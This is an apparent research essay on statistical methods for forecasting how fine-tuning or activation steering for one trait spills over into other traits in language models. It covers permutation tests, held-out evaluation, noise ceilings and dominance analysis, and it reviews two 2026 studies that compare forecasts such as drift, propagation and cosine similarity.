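Hunter and colleagues did 72 supervised fine-tuning runs, each meant to strengthen a trait, and dropped ten that failed to do so. The remaining 62 runs, each measured on 23 other traits, give 1,426 cells. The effective sample is smaller than that because the cells aren't independent. If one run changes its model more than usual, all 23 cells in its row are affected. Cells in the same column share their test questions and usually their "before" score. The forecasts are also linked, since an error in one trait's direction affects every cosine that involves it.

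Ignoring the dependence between cells can make weak evidence look very strong. The partial correlation of 0.16, for example, comes from a single matrix of 24 traits, which has 552 off-diagonal cells. If all 552 were independent, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance in about one in 5,000 studies. If there were only 24 independent observations, it would occur in nearly half of studies. The effective number of independent observations is probably between 24 and 552, and standard formulas don't give it.

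One solution is a permutation test that keeps the structure of the matrix, known as the Mantel test in ecology and the quadratic assignment procedure in social network research. The researchers shuffle the trait names in the table of forecasts, moving rows and columns together, and leave the measured spillovers alone. If cooperation and spitefulness swap names, the forecast for cooperation's effect on sycophancy moves to the cell for spitefulness's effect on sycophancy, and so on. They recompute the correlation after each of thousands of shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original. Every shuffled table has the same internal patterns as the original, including the symmetry of the cosines, so those patterns can't produce a significant result by themselves.

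This simple version tests whether geometry predicts spillover at all. To test whether it adds to the recipient mean, researchers subtract from the geometry forecasts whatever the recipient mean can predict about them, then shuffle only the remainder and leave the baseline unchanged. The p-value comes from comparing how much the real and shuffled remainders improve the fit. When the donors are datasets and the recipients are traits, researchers don't need to shuffle rows and columns together. Shuffling only the datasets keeps each trait's set of forecasts intact and tests whether the predictor matches those forecasts to the right datasets.

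A p-value doesn't show how large the gain is, so researchers should also report an interval for it. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time. Researchers should draw whole donors and whole recipients, so that a donor drawn twice contributes its entire row twice. Hunter and colleagues give bootstrap intervals for their pooled correlations. If they resampled single cells, those intervals are too narrow. The steering study resampled clusters of cells and scored both methods on the same resampled data. This pairing makes a difference between the methods easier to detect, because some behaviours are hard for both to predict.

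### In-sample and held-out gains

Adding a predictor to a regression can't lower R² on the data used to fit it. Even random numbers raise it a little, by an average of

(1 − R² of the baseline) / (n − 2)

where n is the number of independent observations. With a baseline R² of 0.336, this comes to 0.001 for 552 observations and 0.03 for 24. The second figure is larger than the gain of 0.017 in the invented case. A small in-sample gain may therefore mean nothing.

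The fairer test is to fit one regression with the recipient mean alone and another that adds geometry, then compare their errors on cells held out from both fits. If geometry's weight came mostly from chance, adding it increases the error on those cells, giving a negative held-out gain.

Researchers shouldn't choose the held-out cells at random. If they hide cooperation's effect on sycophancy but keep its other 22 effects, a flexible predictor can use those to estimate how strongly cooperation training affected the model. A developer who hasn't yet run the training has none of these measurements, and holding out whole donors reproduces that situation. Holding out whole recipients tests something different. The recipient mean isn't available for a trait that nobody has measured, so researchers have to compare geometry with another baseline.

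Researchers predicting from trait directions must also choose their settings without using the held-out data. These settings include the layer, whether to whiten the activations, and whether to remove a shared component. Reporting the best of many combinations can produce a high correlation even if none of them has predictive value. With 24 independent observations, the best of 20 unrelated and useless predictors would typically reach a correlation of about 0.4. The steering study avoided this problem by choosing its one adjustable setting through nested cross-validation, which repeats the search for each held-out behaviour using only the others.

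### How much is left to predict

Noise in the measurements keeps any forecast from scoring 1, so a gain of 0.017 should be judged against the highest achievable score, called the noise ceiling. To estimate this ceiling, researchers split the test data in half, build the matrix from each half, and correlate the two versions. The Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts this correlation into the reliability of the full matrix. A perfect forecast would have an R² equal to that reliability and a correlation equal to its square root.

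The steering study reports split-half reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.91 and treats these as the highest correlations a forecast could reach. The actual maximum is higher, about 0.89 to 0.95, because both halves of the data contain noise and a perfect forecast would contain none. No forecast in the study scored above 0.52, so measurement noise wasn't the main obstacle.

Suppose the matrix in the invented case has a reliability of 0.80. Noise then accounts for 0.20 of the variance and the recipient mean explains 0.336, which leaves 0.464 for other predictors. Geometry's 0.017 is about 4% of that. This percentage is more informative than geometry's share of the total variance, and in this case it still looks small.

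The ceiling is also lower for a partial correlation than for the full matrix, because removing the recipient effects removes much of the real variation but little of the noise. In this example, removing what the baseline explains would leave 0.664 of the variance, of which 0.464 is real. Even a predictor that captured all of that real variation would reach a partial correlation of only about 0.84.

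For fine-tuning, the two halves should come from separate training runs, since splitting only the test questions gives too high a ceiling. Hunter and colleagues instead use the agreement between models. Their three models' spillover matrices correlate about 0.69 on average, and they treat this as the predictable part. But this agreement isn't a ceiling for a predictor based on one model's activations, because the models may differ for real reasons that such a predictor could in principle capture. Averaging two models' results already gives a correlation of 0.71 with the third.

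### A recipe

To test a geometry predictor against the recipient mean:

1. Train at least some donors twice with different seeds, and measure every recipient twice before training.
2. Hold out one donor at a time. For every cell, compute the recipient mean without that cell's own training run or the held-out one.
3. Choose the layer and other settings, and fit the regressions with and without geometry, using only the remaining donors.
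4. Forecast the held-out row with both regressions. Once every donor has had its turn, report the skill score of the forecasts with geometry, using those without it as the baseline. Base it on squared errors, because the leave-one-out artefact distorts correlations within recipients.
5. Subtract each recipient's average from the spillovers and the geometry forecasts, and report the correlation between the remainders. Repeat this after also removing the donor averages.
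6. Resample whole donors and recipients to get an interval for the gain, and shuffle trait names to get a p-value.
7. Use the repeated runs to estimate how much predictable variance the baseline left, and report the gain as a share of it.

If the interval includes zero, geometry can be dismissed only if the interval's upper end is too small to be a useful gain. With only 24 traits, the interval may be wide enough to include both no gain and a useful one, in which case the study was too small to decide.

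## Dividing explained variance among correlated predictors

The previous section's test attributes to the recipient mean all the variance that it and geometry both explain. Adding geometry first would attribute that variance to geometry instead. The order can matter a great deal. Luchman (2024), in *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis*, predicts the fuel economy of 32 cars from their transmission type, number of cylinders and number of carburettors. Transmission type raises R² by 0.40 if the model already contains carburettors, but by only 0.03 if it contains cylinders instead.

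*Dominance Analysis* (Budescu, 1993) introduced the method of the same name. Researchers fit a regression on every subset of the predictors and compare what each predictor adds to the others, so they don't have to choose an order for the predictors.

### Three forms of dominance

Predictor X completely dominates predictor Y if X adds more than Y to every model that contains neither of them. This is difficult to achieve, as *Comparing the Relative Importance of Predictors of Intention to Use Bicycles* notes, so Azen and Budescu added two weaker forms in 2003. X conditionally dominates Y if its average gain is larger at every model size: on its own, when it joins one other predictor, when it joins two, and so on. X generally dominates Y if it has the larger value of

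D(X) = (1/p) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₚ₋₁)

where p is the number of predictors and gₖ is the average gain from adding X to models with k other predictors. Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but neither implication works in reverse.

Suppose researchers have three forecasts of spillover: the recipient mean (B), a forecast from the geometry of trait directions (G), and the forecast of a language model that has read the training data (L). With invented figures, the seven possible regressions fit as follows:

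| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| B | 0.34 |
| G | 0.12 |
| L | 0.20 |
| B and G | 0.36 |
| B and L | 0.42 |
| G and L | 0.25 |
| B, G and L | 0.43 |

G adds 0.02 to B and 0.05 to L, for an average of 0.035, and 0.01 to the two together. The same subtractions for the other predictors give:

| Predictor | Alone | Added to one other (average) | Added to both others | General dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
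| B | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| L | 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.125 |
| G | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.055 |

The last column is the average of the other three, and its entries add up to 0.43, the R² of the full model. Here the ranking is the same under all three forms of dominance. L completely dominates G, for example, because it explains more alone (0.20 against 0.12) and adds more to B (0.08 against 0.02).

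The ranking would be less clear if L overlapped more with the baseline. Suppose B and L together explain 0.37, B and G explain 0.38, and all three explain 0.40, with the other figures unchanged. L still has higher general dominance than G, 0.10 against 0.065, because it explains much more alone. But G now adds more to B than L does, 0.04 against 0.03, so L no longer completely dominates G. L doesn't conditionally dominate G either, because complete and conditional dominance always agree when there are only three predictors. A developer who already has the recipient mean and can add only one more predictor should choose G, even though L has higher general dominance.

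### Credit and loss

In the original example, G gets credit for 0.055 of the variance, but dropping it from the full model would lower R² by only 0.01. The credit is larger because it includes a share of the information that G has in common with B and L, which those two still provide when G is dropped. The drop in R² is G's squared semi-partial correlation, which the psychologist Richard Darlington called a predictor's "usefulness" in 1968.

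A practitioner who already has the baseline wants to know how much of the explained variance they would lose by ignoring geometry, which is about 2%. Reporting that geometry accounts for 13% of the explained variance (0.055/0.43) would be correct but would mislead this practitioner.

The credit averages over different situations, so it is hard to apply to any particular forecast. For a new recipient, B isn't available, and G adds 0.12 alone or 0.05 if L is available. When B is available, G adds 0.02, or 0.01 if L is available too. A forecaster knows which situation applies and can use that figure instead of the average.

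Researchers can also adapt dominance analysis for a practitioner who has a baseline. The software manual *Dominance Analysis Methods* (Luchman, 2026) describes an option that keeps chosen predictors in every model and divides only the remaining R² among the others. Keeping B in every model leaves 0.09 to divide between G and L. G gets (0.02 + 0.01)/2 = 0.015, and L gets (0.08 + 0.07)/2 = 0.075.

Shared credit makes more sense when the aim is explanation. In the previous section's two-predictor example, geometry added nothing once its correlation with the baseline reached about 0.60. General dominance would still give it 0.06, half of the 0.12 it explains alone. Grömping defends this kind of result in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007). A predictor can add nothing to a regression because it affects the outcome entirely through the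 other predictors, and it would then be wrong to give it no credit.

Something similar could happen with side effects. Suppose the movement in activations that training runs share makes some traits change easily. The recipient mean would reflect the result, and geometry might add nothing to it even though geometry describes the cause. But geometry might also add nothing because it merely correlates with whatever makes traits easy to change. The regression would look the same in both cases, so a credit of 0.06 can't show which explanation is right.

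### Shapley values

Several fields have invented general dominance independently. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed the same calculation in a 1980 textbook, and statisticians often call it LMG after them. They add the predictors one at a time, record how much each raises R², and average over all possible orders. Three predictors have six orders:

| Order of entry | Gain when G enters |
|---|---|
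| G, B, L | 0.12 |
| G, L, B | 0.12 |
| B, G, L | 0.02 |
| L, G, B | 0.05 |
| B, L, G | 0.01 |
| L, B, G | 0.01 |

The average is 0.33/6 = 0.055, as before.

This method is also the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In this case the players are the predictors, and a group's winnings are the R² it achieves. Machine-learning researchers now use Shapley values widely to explain models' predictions. The connection to game theory gives the method a respectable mathematical basis, but a fair division of winnings isn't necessarily what a forecaster needs. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) reviews the alternatives and concludes that none has a convincing theoretical basis, although some are useful for a crude assessment.

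One alternative, proportional marginal variance decomposition, averages over the same orders but gives more weight to those in which the strongest predictors enter early. Barry Feldman designed it so that a predictor with a coefficient of zero in the full regression gets no credit. In the example, it gives B about 0.305, L 0.11 and G 0.015, so G's credit is much closer to its loss of 0.01. However, in Grömping's simulations, the method's estimates varied distinctly more than LMG's when the predictors were positively correlated with one another, as the three forecasts would be here.

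### Relative weights

Dominance analysis of p predictors needs 2^p − 1 regressions, as *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (2026) notes. That is seven for three predictors and more than a million for 20. Jeff Johnson's relative weights, introduced in 2000, approximate the result without fitting all those models.

The method first replaces the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins that are as close to the originals as possible. If X is the table of standardised predictors, the stand-ins are

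Z = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

Because the stand-ins don't overlap, the variance that each explains is simply its squared correlation with the outcome. The method then passes this variance back to the original predictors:

weight of predictor i = Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ² ρⱼ²

Here ρⱼ is the correlation of stand-in j with the outcome, and ℓᵢⱼ is its correlation with predictor i.

The R² values in the example are consistent with correlations of about 0.37 between B and G and 0.30 for each of the other pairs. With those correlations, the stand-ins for B, L and G explain about 0.258, 0.124 and 0.045 of the variance. G gets 95% of the variance its own stand-in explains, 3% of what B's explains and 2% of what L's explains, for a total weight of 0.053. The weights for B and L are 0.249 and 0.125, so all three weights are very close to the general dominance values.

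Thomas, Zumbo and colleagues argued in 2014 that relative weights are theoretically flawed and that researchers should stop using them. The uncorrelated stand-ins can represent strongly correlated predictors poorly, and they objected to how Johnson's second step links the stand-ins back to the original predictors. They also proved that with two predictors, relative weights are identical to general dominance weights.

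Grömping thinks the condemnation is too strong, but still prefers dominance analysis where it is feasible. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, defend relative weights as one of many ways to approximate general dominance. This seems a fair defence of using relative weights in practice, though it gives them no meaning beyond approximating general dominance.

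In Chang and Chen's simulations, relative weights usually approximated general dominance well. The average Kendall correlation between their rankings was 0.94 with three predictors and 0.88 with ten. But when the predictors shared a strong component, relative weights pulled all the values towards their average, overrating weak predictors and underrating strong ones. A study that used the same trait directions at 30 neighbouring layers as separate predictors could easily run into this problem. With only three or four forecasts to compare, there is no reason to use an approximation.

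### What can distort the credit

The credit a predictor gets depends on which other predictors the researchers include. Without L, G's general dominance would be (0.12 + 0.02)/2 = 0.07 instead of 0.055. Leaving out a strong competing predictor can therefore make geometry look more important.

Near-duplicates cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the researchers add a second geometry forecast that is practically identical to the first, perhaps because it uses the next layer. The full model still has an R² of 0.43, but the credits change:

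| Predictor | With one geometry forecast | With two identical ones |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0.238 |
| L | 0.125 | 0.118 |
| Each geometry forecast | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Geometry in total | 0.055 | 0.073 |

Each copy gets less credit than the original did, but geometry's total credit rises as copies are added and would approach 0.12, the amount it explains alone. Removing any one copy would lose nothing, because the others contain the same information. Researchers can avoid this by grouping related predictors and adding or removing each group as a whole. Luchman (2015), in *Determining subgroup difference importance with complex survey designs*, does this with the categories of each survey variable.

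That survey analysis also shows why researchers should report the total R² alongside each variable's share. The analysis attributed 63% of the R² for political party affiliation to how urban an area respondents lived in. But the total R² for all four variables was only 0.0073, using a version of R² suited to ordered categories.

Adding a predictor never lowers in-sample R², so no predictor can receive negative credit. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) makes this point for any measure of fit with this property. In the example, with 24 independent observations, a fourth predictor made of random numbers would receive an average credit of about 0.035, almost two-thirds as much as geometry.

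Adjusted R², which penalises each extra predictor, reduces this problem. *Mapping neurotransmitter systems to the structural and functional organization* uses it in a dominance analysis of brain data. For a spillover matrix, however, the usual adjustment would treat every cell as an independent observation and so correct too little. Calculating R² on held-out donors for every subset of predictors would be better. Dominance analysis allows this because it works with any single-number measure of fit, and a useless predictor could then receive negative credit.

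The credits also need intervals. In some of Grömping's simulations, bootstrap intervals for LMG failed to contain the true value up to about twice as often as they should have. Both this and the need to resample whole donors and recipients are reasons for caution about small differences in rank.

A large share of the explained variance doesn't show that changing a predictor would change the outcome. Grömping warns that intervening on one predictor may also change the correlations among the predictors. If geometry received a large share, for example, a developer might try to prevent side effects by training a model so that its trait directions are further apart. The cosine similarities between the directions could fall while the side effects stayed the same, or the change could make some traits easier to shift, and only an experiment would show which happens.

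*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* uses dominance analysis to compare how much a game's structure and the story around it affect each language model's choices. But the main studies that compare predictors of side effects, by Hunter and colleagues, by Chen and colleagues and in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, don't use it. If future studies published the held-out R² of every combination of their predictors, readers could run the analysis and look up how much a predictor adds to the baselines they already have.

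## Two studies that measured side effects for every pair of traits

In 2026, two research teams measured large spillover matrices and scored the recipient mean alongside other forecasts. Hunter and colleagues measured the side effects of fine-tuning but didn't score any forecasts computed from activations. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* compares several such forecasts with the recipient mean, but it studies steering rather than fine-tuning.

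### Fine-tuning for 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, from agreeableness to power-seeking, in Qwen3.5-9B and its base model, and in the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Two of their four methods changed only the prompt, either by asking for the trait in a system prompt or by including eight example answers (in-context learning). The other two changed the weights. Supervised fine-tuning used 50 example answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, used the judge's score for the trait as the reward. The researchers dropped 24 of the 240 runs because they barely changed the target trait.

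For supervised fine-tuning, these are the Spearman correlations between each forecast and the measured spillover, pooled over all pairs of traits and all models:

| Forecast | What it requires | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same training on the other two models | Two other fine-tuned models | 0.71 |
| Drift (the recipient mean) | Runs for other traits on the same model | 0.58 |
| System prompt for the donor trait | Answers from the prompted model | 0.58 |
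| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | Descriptions of the traits and tests | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Neutral training | Three neutral runs on the same model | 0.34 |
| The model's own forecast | Answers to questions about its training | About 0.24 |
| Symmetry (the reverse effect) | A run that targets the recipient | 0.18 |

The figures don't all cover the same cells. For example, the system-prompt result leaves out the base model, so its tie with drift is only approximate.

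Only copying from other models clearly predicted spillover better than drift, even though drift doesn't depend on what the training was for. If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary ones, drift explains 34% of the variance in spillover and copying explains 50%, so using both must explain at least 16 percentage points more than drift alone. Most of that gain probably comes from differences between donors, which drift doesn't capture, though some of it may only reflect which donors have strong effects in general.

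The system prompt may be the most challenging baseline for a forecast from activations, because it works for a new donor and requires neither training nor looking inside the model. In-context learning was a less dependable substitute for training, with a correlation of 0.67 on the base model but only 0.16 on Qwen3.5-9B.

Spillover also depends on the training method. On the same model, the effects of GRPO and supervised fine-tuning correlated at only 0.42. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning therefore shouldn't rely on a recipient mean from supervised runs.

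Symmetry was a poor forecast for supervised fine-tuning (0.18) but a good one for GRPO (0.56). This matters for cosine, which always gives the same forecast in both directions. Suppose the effects A→B and B→A vary equally and have a correlation of ρ. The best symmetric forecast is their average, and its correlation with either effect is

√[(1 + ρ) / 2]

With ρ = 0.18 this is 0.77, and with ρ = 0.56 it is 0.88. So the asymmetry of supervised fine-tuning doesn't by itself prevent cosine from beating drift's 0.58. But cosine would have to match the true average effect of each pair very closely, and there is no evidence that it does.

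Claude could read the test questions and grading rubrics but not the results. In most conditions the researchers also gave it a theory of generalisation to apply, such as that fine-tuning teaches surface style. The best theory did no better than letting Claude use its own judgment. Three runs with the same prompt scored between 0.29 and 0.35, so small differences between theories mean little. The models predicted the direction of their own changes correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's best forecasts.

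A forecast can still be useful when its pooled correlation is low. In one condition, Claude assumed that traits go together in models as they do in people. The forecast's pooled correlation was only 0.32, but its correlations with spillover onto narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence, each taken separately, were 0.49 to 0.71. For self-preservation, the correlation was −0.14. Drift can't help anyone decide which kind of training will raise power-seeking most, so the forecast from human psychology would be the better choice for that decision despite its lower pooled score.

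### What drift measures

Drift differs a good deal from the shift after neutral training. Here are three of the larger changes in Qwen3.5-9B, in standard deviations:

| Trait | Drift | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Care for the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Both kinds of training move these traits in the same direction, but neutral training moves them much less. Across all traits and models, the shifts from the two kinds of training had a correlation of 0.46. The disturbance that any training causes therefore doesn't explain most of the drift.

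Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly undoes assistant training and so moves each trait back towards its level in the base model. The correlation of 0.88 between drift and the gap to the base model supports this account, but it is probably too high. Both quantities subtract the same score:

drift = score after training − score before training

gap = base model's score − score before training

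If the test happened to overstate Qwen3.5-9B's care for users before training, both numbers would be too low, and this shared error would raise the correlation. Controlling for the score before training removes this problem, so the partial correlation of 0.72 is more reliable. It is still high for 24 traits. Neutral training also moved Qwen3.5-9B towards its base model, with a correlation of 0.43. But this evidence comes from only one of the three models, because Qwen3.5-9B-Base has no earlier assistant training to undo and the study didn't include Nemotron's base model.

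The choice of donors may also have affected the drift. On Qwen3.5-9B, the supervised runs failed for agreeableness, caring about animals, caring about the user, honesty and humility, and neuroticism. Without those runs, the average gives more weight to donors such as narcissism and power-seeking, which could exaggerate the fall in care. A developer who mostly trains models to be kinder or more helpful might see a different drift.

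### The shared shift in activations

No forecast in this comparison used measured activations. In one condition, called "representation geometry", the researchers told Claude to assume that traits are directions in activation space and that spillover is proportional to how closely those directions align. Claude had no access to the models' activations and gave the same forecast for all three models. Its score reflects how well it could reason from a theory, so it isn't evidence for or against forecasts from measured trait directions.

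Hunter and colleagues examined activations in a separate experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, which used an earlier version of their dataset and 50 neutral prompts. The 276 positive cosines between activation movements ranged from 0.09 to 0.84, roughly what a shared shift would produce. With a shared component of 52% of each movement's length, two movements with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.52² = 0.27.

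The researchers then removed the shared component and looked for traits that moved in opposite directions. In the behavioural data, some pairs tended to do this, such as caring about people and acquiring resources. In the activations, those pairs were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). The behavioural data also had six clusters of traits, but only one, which the researchers call empathy, appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

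This is mildly discouraging for the idea that the geometry of activations mirrors how traits are related. But neutral prompts may not bring out much of the difference between caring and greed. The researchers also measured the movements in models that had already been trained, and compared them with clusters of traits, not individual spillovers. It is still unknown how well trait directions from the original model would predict those spillovers.

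A preliminary analysis on an online forum compared several models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, while the models played dozens of different roles. It found another kind of shared shift: within each fine-tuned model, the activations for all the roles moved in broadly the same direction. This also happened in a model that stayed aligned, so the shift isn't a reliable sign of misalignment. Steering against it reduced misalignment in Qwen models but not in Llama.

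Fine-tuning also leaves traces of the particular data it used. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that an AI agent can use activation differences to work out what a model's narrow training was about. The traces remained detectable even when the fine-tuned model was compared with its base model, where the differences also include all the changes from assistant training. A large shared shift can therefore coexist with information specific to the donor. A forecaster needs to know whether that information is available before training and whether it predicts changes in other traits.

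### Steering 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its 67 behaviours are mostly ways of assisting people, such as taking initiative, using analogies or refusing strictly. The researchers steered each model at five strengths, from negative to positive, and collected four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength, for a total of 1,920 answers per donor. A judge graded every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4, and each cell of the matrix records how the grade changed as the steering strength increased.

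Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed grades by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so these effects aren't just the result of disturbing the model. The grades are less certain, because when a person rated examples of 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the person's ranking agreed well with the judge's for only four of them.

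The table gives each forecast's average correlation with the measured effects for donors and recipients whose results the researchers had hidden. It covers only recipients that the probes could detect reliably:

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B, new donor | Gemma-3-4B, new recipient | Gemma-3-12B, new donor | Gemma-3-12B, new recipient | Qwen2.5-7B, new donor | Qwen2.5-7B, new recipient | Wins over recipient mean |
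|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.145 | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.282 | 0.229 | 3 of 6 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 5 of 6 |
| Propagation | 0.354 | 0.269 | 0.393 | 0.341 | 0.352 | 0.365 | 6 of 6 |
| Recipient mean | 0.262 | 0.149 | 0.191 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.134 | – |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.466 | 0.323 | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.516 | 6 of 6 |

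Propagation, which carries a steering direction through a fitted map and reads the result with a probe, beat the recipient mean in every column. Raw cosine, the usual check for side effects, beat that mean only half the time. A popular version of that check, the steering direction's cosine with the refusal direction, did even worse, since its correlation with the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models.

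Leaving out recipients with poor probes favours the methods that use probes. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with all 67 recipients, though without cosine or nearest neighbour:

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B, new donor | Gemma-3-4B, new recipient | Gemma-3-12B, new donor | Gemma-3-12B, new recipient | Qwen2.5-7B, new donor | Qwen2.5-7B, new recipient | Wins over recipient mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
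| Propagation | 0.221 | 0.162 | 0.299 | 0.227 | 0.267 | 0.297 | 5 of 6 |
| Recipient mean | 0.257 | 0.105 | 0.211 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.146 | – |

Propagation now loses for new donors on Gemma-3-4B. The recipient mean hardly changed there, because it doesn't depend on probes.

The three new-recipient columns are a weaker test than they appear because an ordinary recipient mean isn't available as the baseline. The baseline is presumably some other average, such as each donor's mean effect on the remaining behaviours. The new-donor columns are the proper test against the recipient mean. Propagation beat it three out of three times with the selected recipients and two out of three with all of them. Whitened cosine beat it two out of three times, and raw cosine beat it only on Qwen2.5-7B.

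### The effect of tuning

Propagation's win on Gemma-3-4B depends heavily on one setting, the ridge strength used to fit the map between layers. The main results use a tuned strength, but the researchers also report scores with a fixed one. For new donors and the selected recipients, the results were:

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation, tuned strength | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
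| Propagation, fixed strength | 0.269 | 0.326 | 0.352 |
| Recipient mean | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.150 |

Without tuning, propagation's lead on Gemma-3-4B shrinks from 0.092 to 0.007, which is effectively a tie. Small changes in the standard for selecting recipients put the recipient mean ahead. On the other two models, the lead is large either way.

The tuning never used the hidden behaviour's own results, but it did use other measured side effects. The fixed-strength scores are therefore more realistic for someone who has measured none. That person couldn't choose the strength by checking how well the map reproduces ordinary activations either, because the best strength for forecasting was higher than the best strength for reproducing activations in all three models. The researchers disclose that they introduced the tuning after the fixed version had lost to a simpler probe method on Gemma-3-12B.

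Someone who has the measurements for tuning can also use the nearest neighbour, which beat propagation significantly in four of the six columns. But adding the propagation forecast to the nearest neighbour improved the score in all six, for example from 0.518 to 0.550 for new donors on Gemma-3-12B. This is good evidence that propagation adds information the nearest neighbour lacks, though the nearest neighbour is only a partly naive baseline.

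The activations probably contain much more information than propagation extracts. Most of its error on the Gemma models, and all of it on Qwen2.5-7B, came from the probes. When the researchers steered a model and fed the actual change in activations to the same probes, the scores for new donors were 0.33 to 0.45. Probes fitted to measured side effects raised the scores to 0.65 to 0.70. That method isn't a practical alternative, because it requires a large matrix of measured side effects and the steering run whose effects are being predicted, but it shows that better probes could improve predictions a lot.

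### Effect size and direction

Rank correlation with signed effects measures how well a method predicts both how much a behaviour will change and whether it will rise or fall. The recipient mean is better at predicting the size of the change, while propagation is better at predicting its direction.

To test the first question, the researchers took the five recipients that each method expected to change most for each donor. They then counted how many of those effects were among the largest tenth in that model:

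| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient mean | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Propagation | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Random choices would score about 0.10, so propagation does better than chance, but the recipient mean identifies far more of the large effects. An auditor with time to check only five behaviours would do better with the recipient mean or the nearest neighbour. The recipient alone explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variance in effect size in the three models, compared with 8%, 15% and 5% for the donor alone.

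A behaviour that usually changes a lot may still change in either direction. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points, while steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.90. These two large changes average only +0.10. A forecaster who knows that initiative is sensitive can expect a big effect, but needs to know something about the trait being steered towards to predict its direction.

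To test predictions of direction, the researchers looked at the 10% of effects that propagation predicted to be largest. Propagation got the sign right for 68%, 78% and 71% of them in the three models, while always predicting the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. Predicting each recipient's usual direction would have been a harder baseline to beat, since some behaviours may increase under most donors.

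Raw cosine did almost as well on its own most confident tenth, at 66%, 75% and 67%. On matching sets of cells, propagation led by 1.4, 2.3 and 4.1 percentage points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Propagation has a clearer advantage in ranking whole profiles of side effects and in covering more behaviours. Cosine requires a working steering direction for the recipient, which was missing for 19% to 28% of the effects that propagation flagged.

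Does propagation predict anything beyond the recipients' averages? The researchers subtracted those averages from the measured effects and scored the forecasts again, using all 67 recipients:

| Model | Original score for new donors | After removing recipient averages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.221 | 0.187 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.267 | 0.256 |

Most of the score remained, so propagation does contain information about donors. The researchers report this test for only two of the three models.

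The information about donors may be fairly crude, though. A single pattern, in which some donors make the model elaborate and others make it terse, accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Elaboration raises initiative, examples and explanations, and lowers brevity. A forecaster could do quite well by placing each donor on a scale from terse to elaborate, and subtracting the recipient averages wouldn't remove that advantage. A donor's place on the scale correlated at least 0.93 with how much steering lengthened the answers. Length is only part of the explanation, since a model that used only each donor's effect on length and each recipient's sensitivity to length explained 11% to 19% of the variance in effects.

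The comparison is less clear for safety behaviours. On a core set of four, propagation had a higher correlation than the recipient mean on both Gemma-3-4B (0.175 vs. 0.044) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.232 vs. 0.096), but a correlation over four points is very noisy. On a broader set of ten, the recipient mean had the higher correlation on both Gemma (0.129 vs. 0.114) and Qwen (0.181 vs. 0.070).

### Why the two sets of results can't be combined

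The two studies don't show whether propagation would beat drift at predicting the effects of fine-tuning, and drift's score of 0.58 can't be compared directly with propagation's score of about 0.35. In the pooled correlations of Hunter and colleagues, a forecast scores higher if it captures which recipients move most and how the models differ, while the steering scores are averages over separate behaviours. The studies also used different traits and models.

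There is also a deeper difference. The steering matrix records a slope from negative to positive steering, so any effect that is the same in both directions disappears. Suppose that a push either towards or away from formality lowers care for the user by 0.3 points. The grades might then be:

| Steering strength | Care for the user |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 3.0 |
| +1 | 2.7 |

The slope is zero, so the steering matrix shows no side effect. If fine-tuning for formality and fine-tuning for informality each lowered care by 0.3 points, the fine-tuning matrix would show −0.3 for both, and this shared drop would become part of the drift. The steering study's design therefore excludes much of what could make the recipient mean such a strong baseline in fine-tuning, so its own recipient mean is easier to beat.

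The missing experiment would take fairly little work because it wouldn't require fine-tuning another model. Hunter and colleagues have published their code and data, and trait directions come from the original models. Someone could compute the directions, use them to predict the existing spillover matrix, and measure whether they improve on predictions from drift alone, and by how much.

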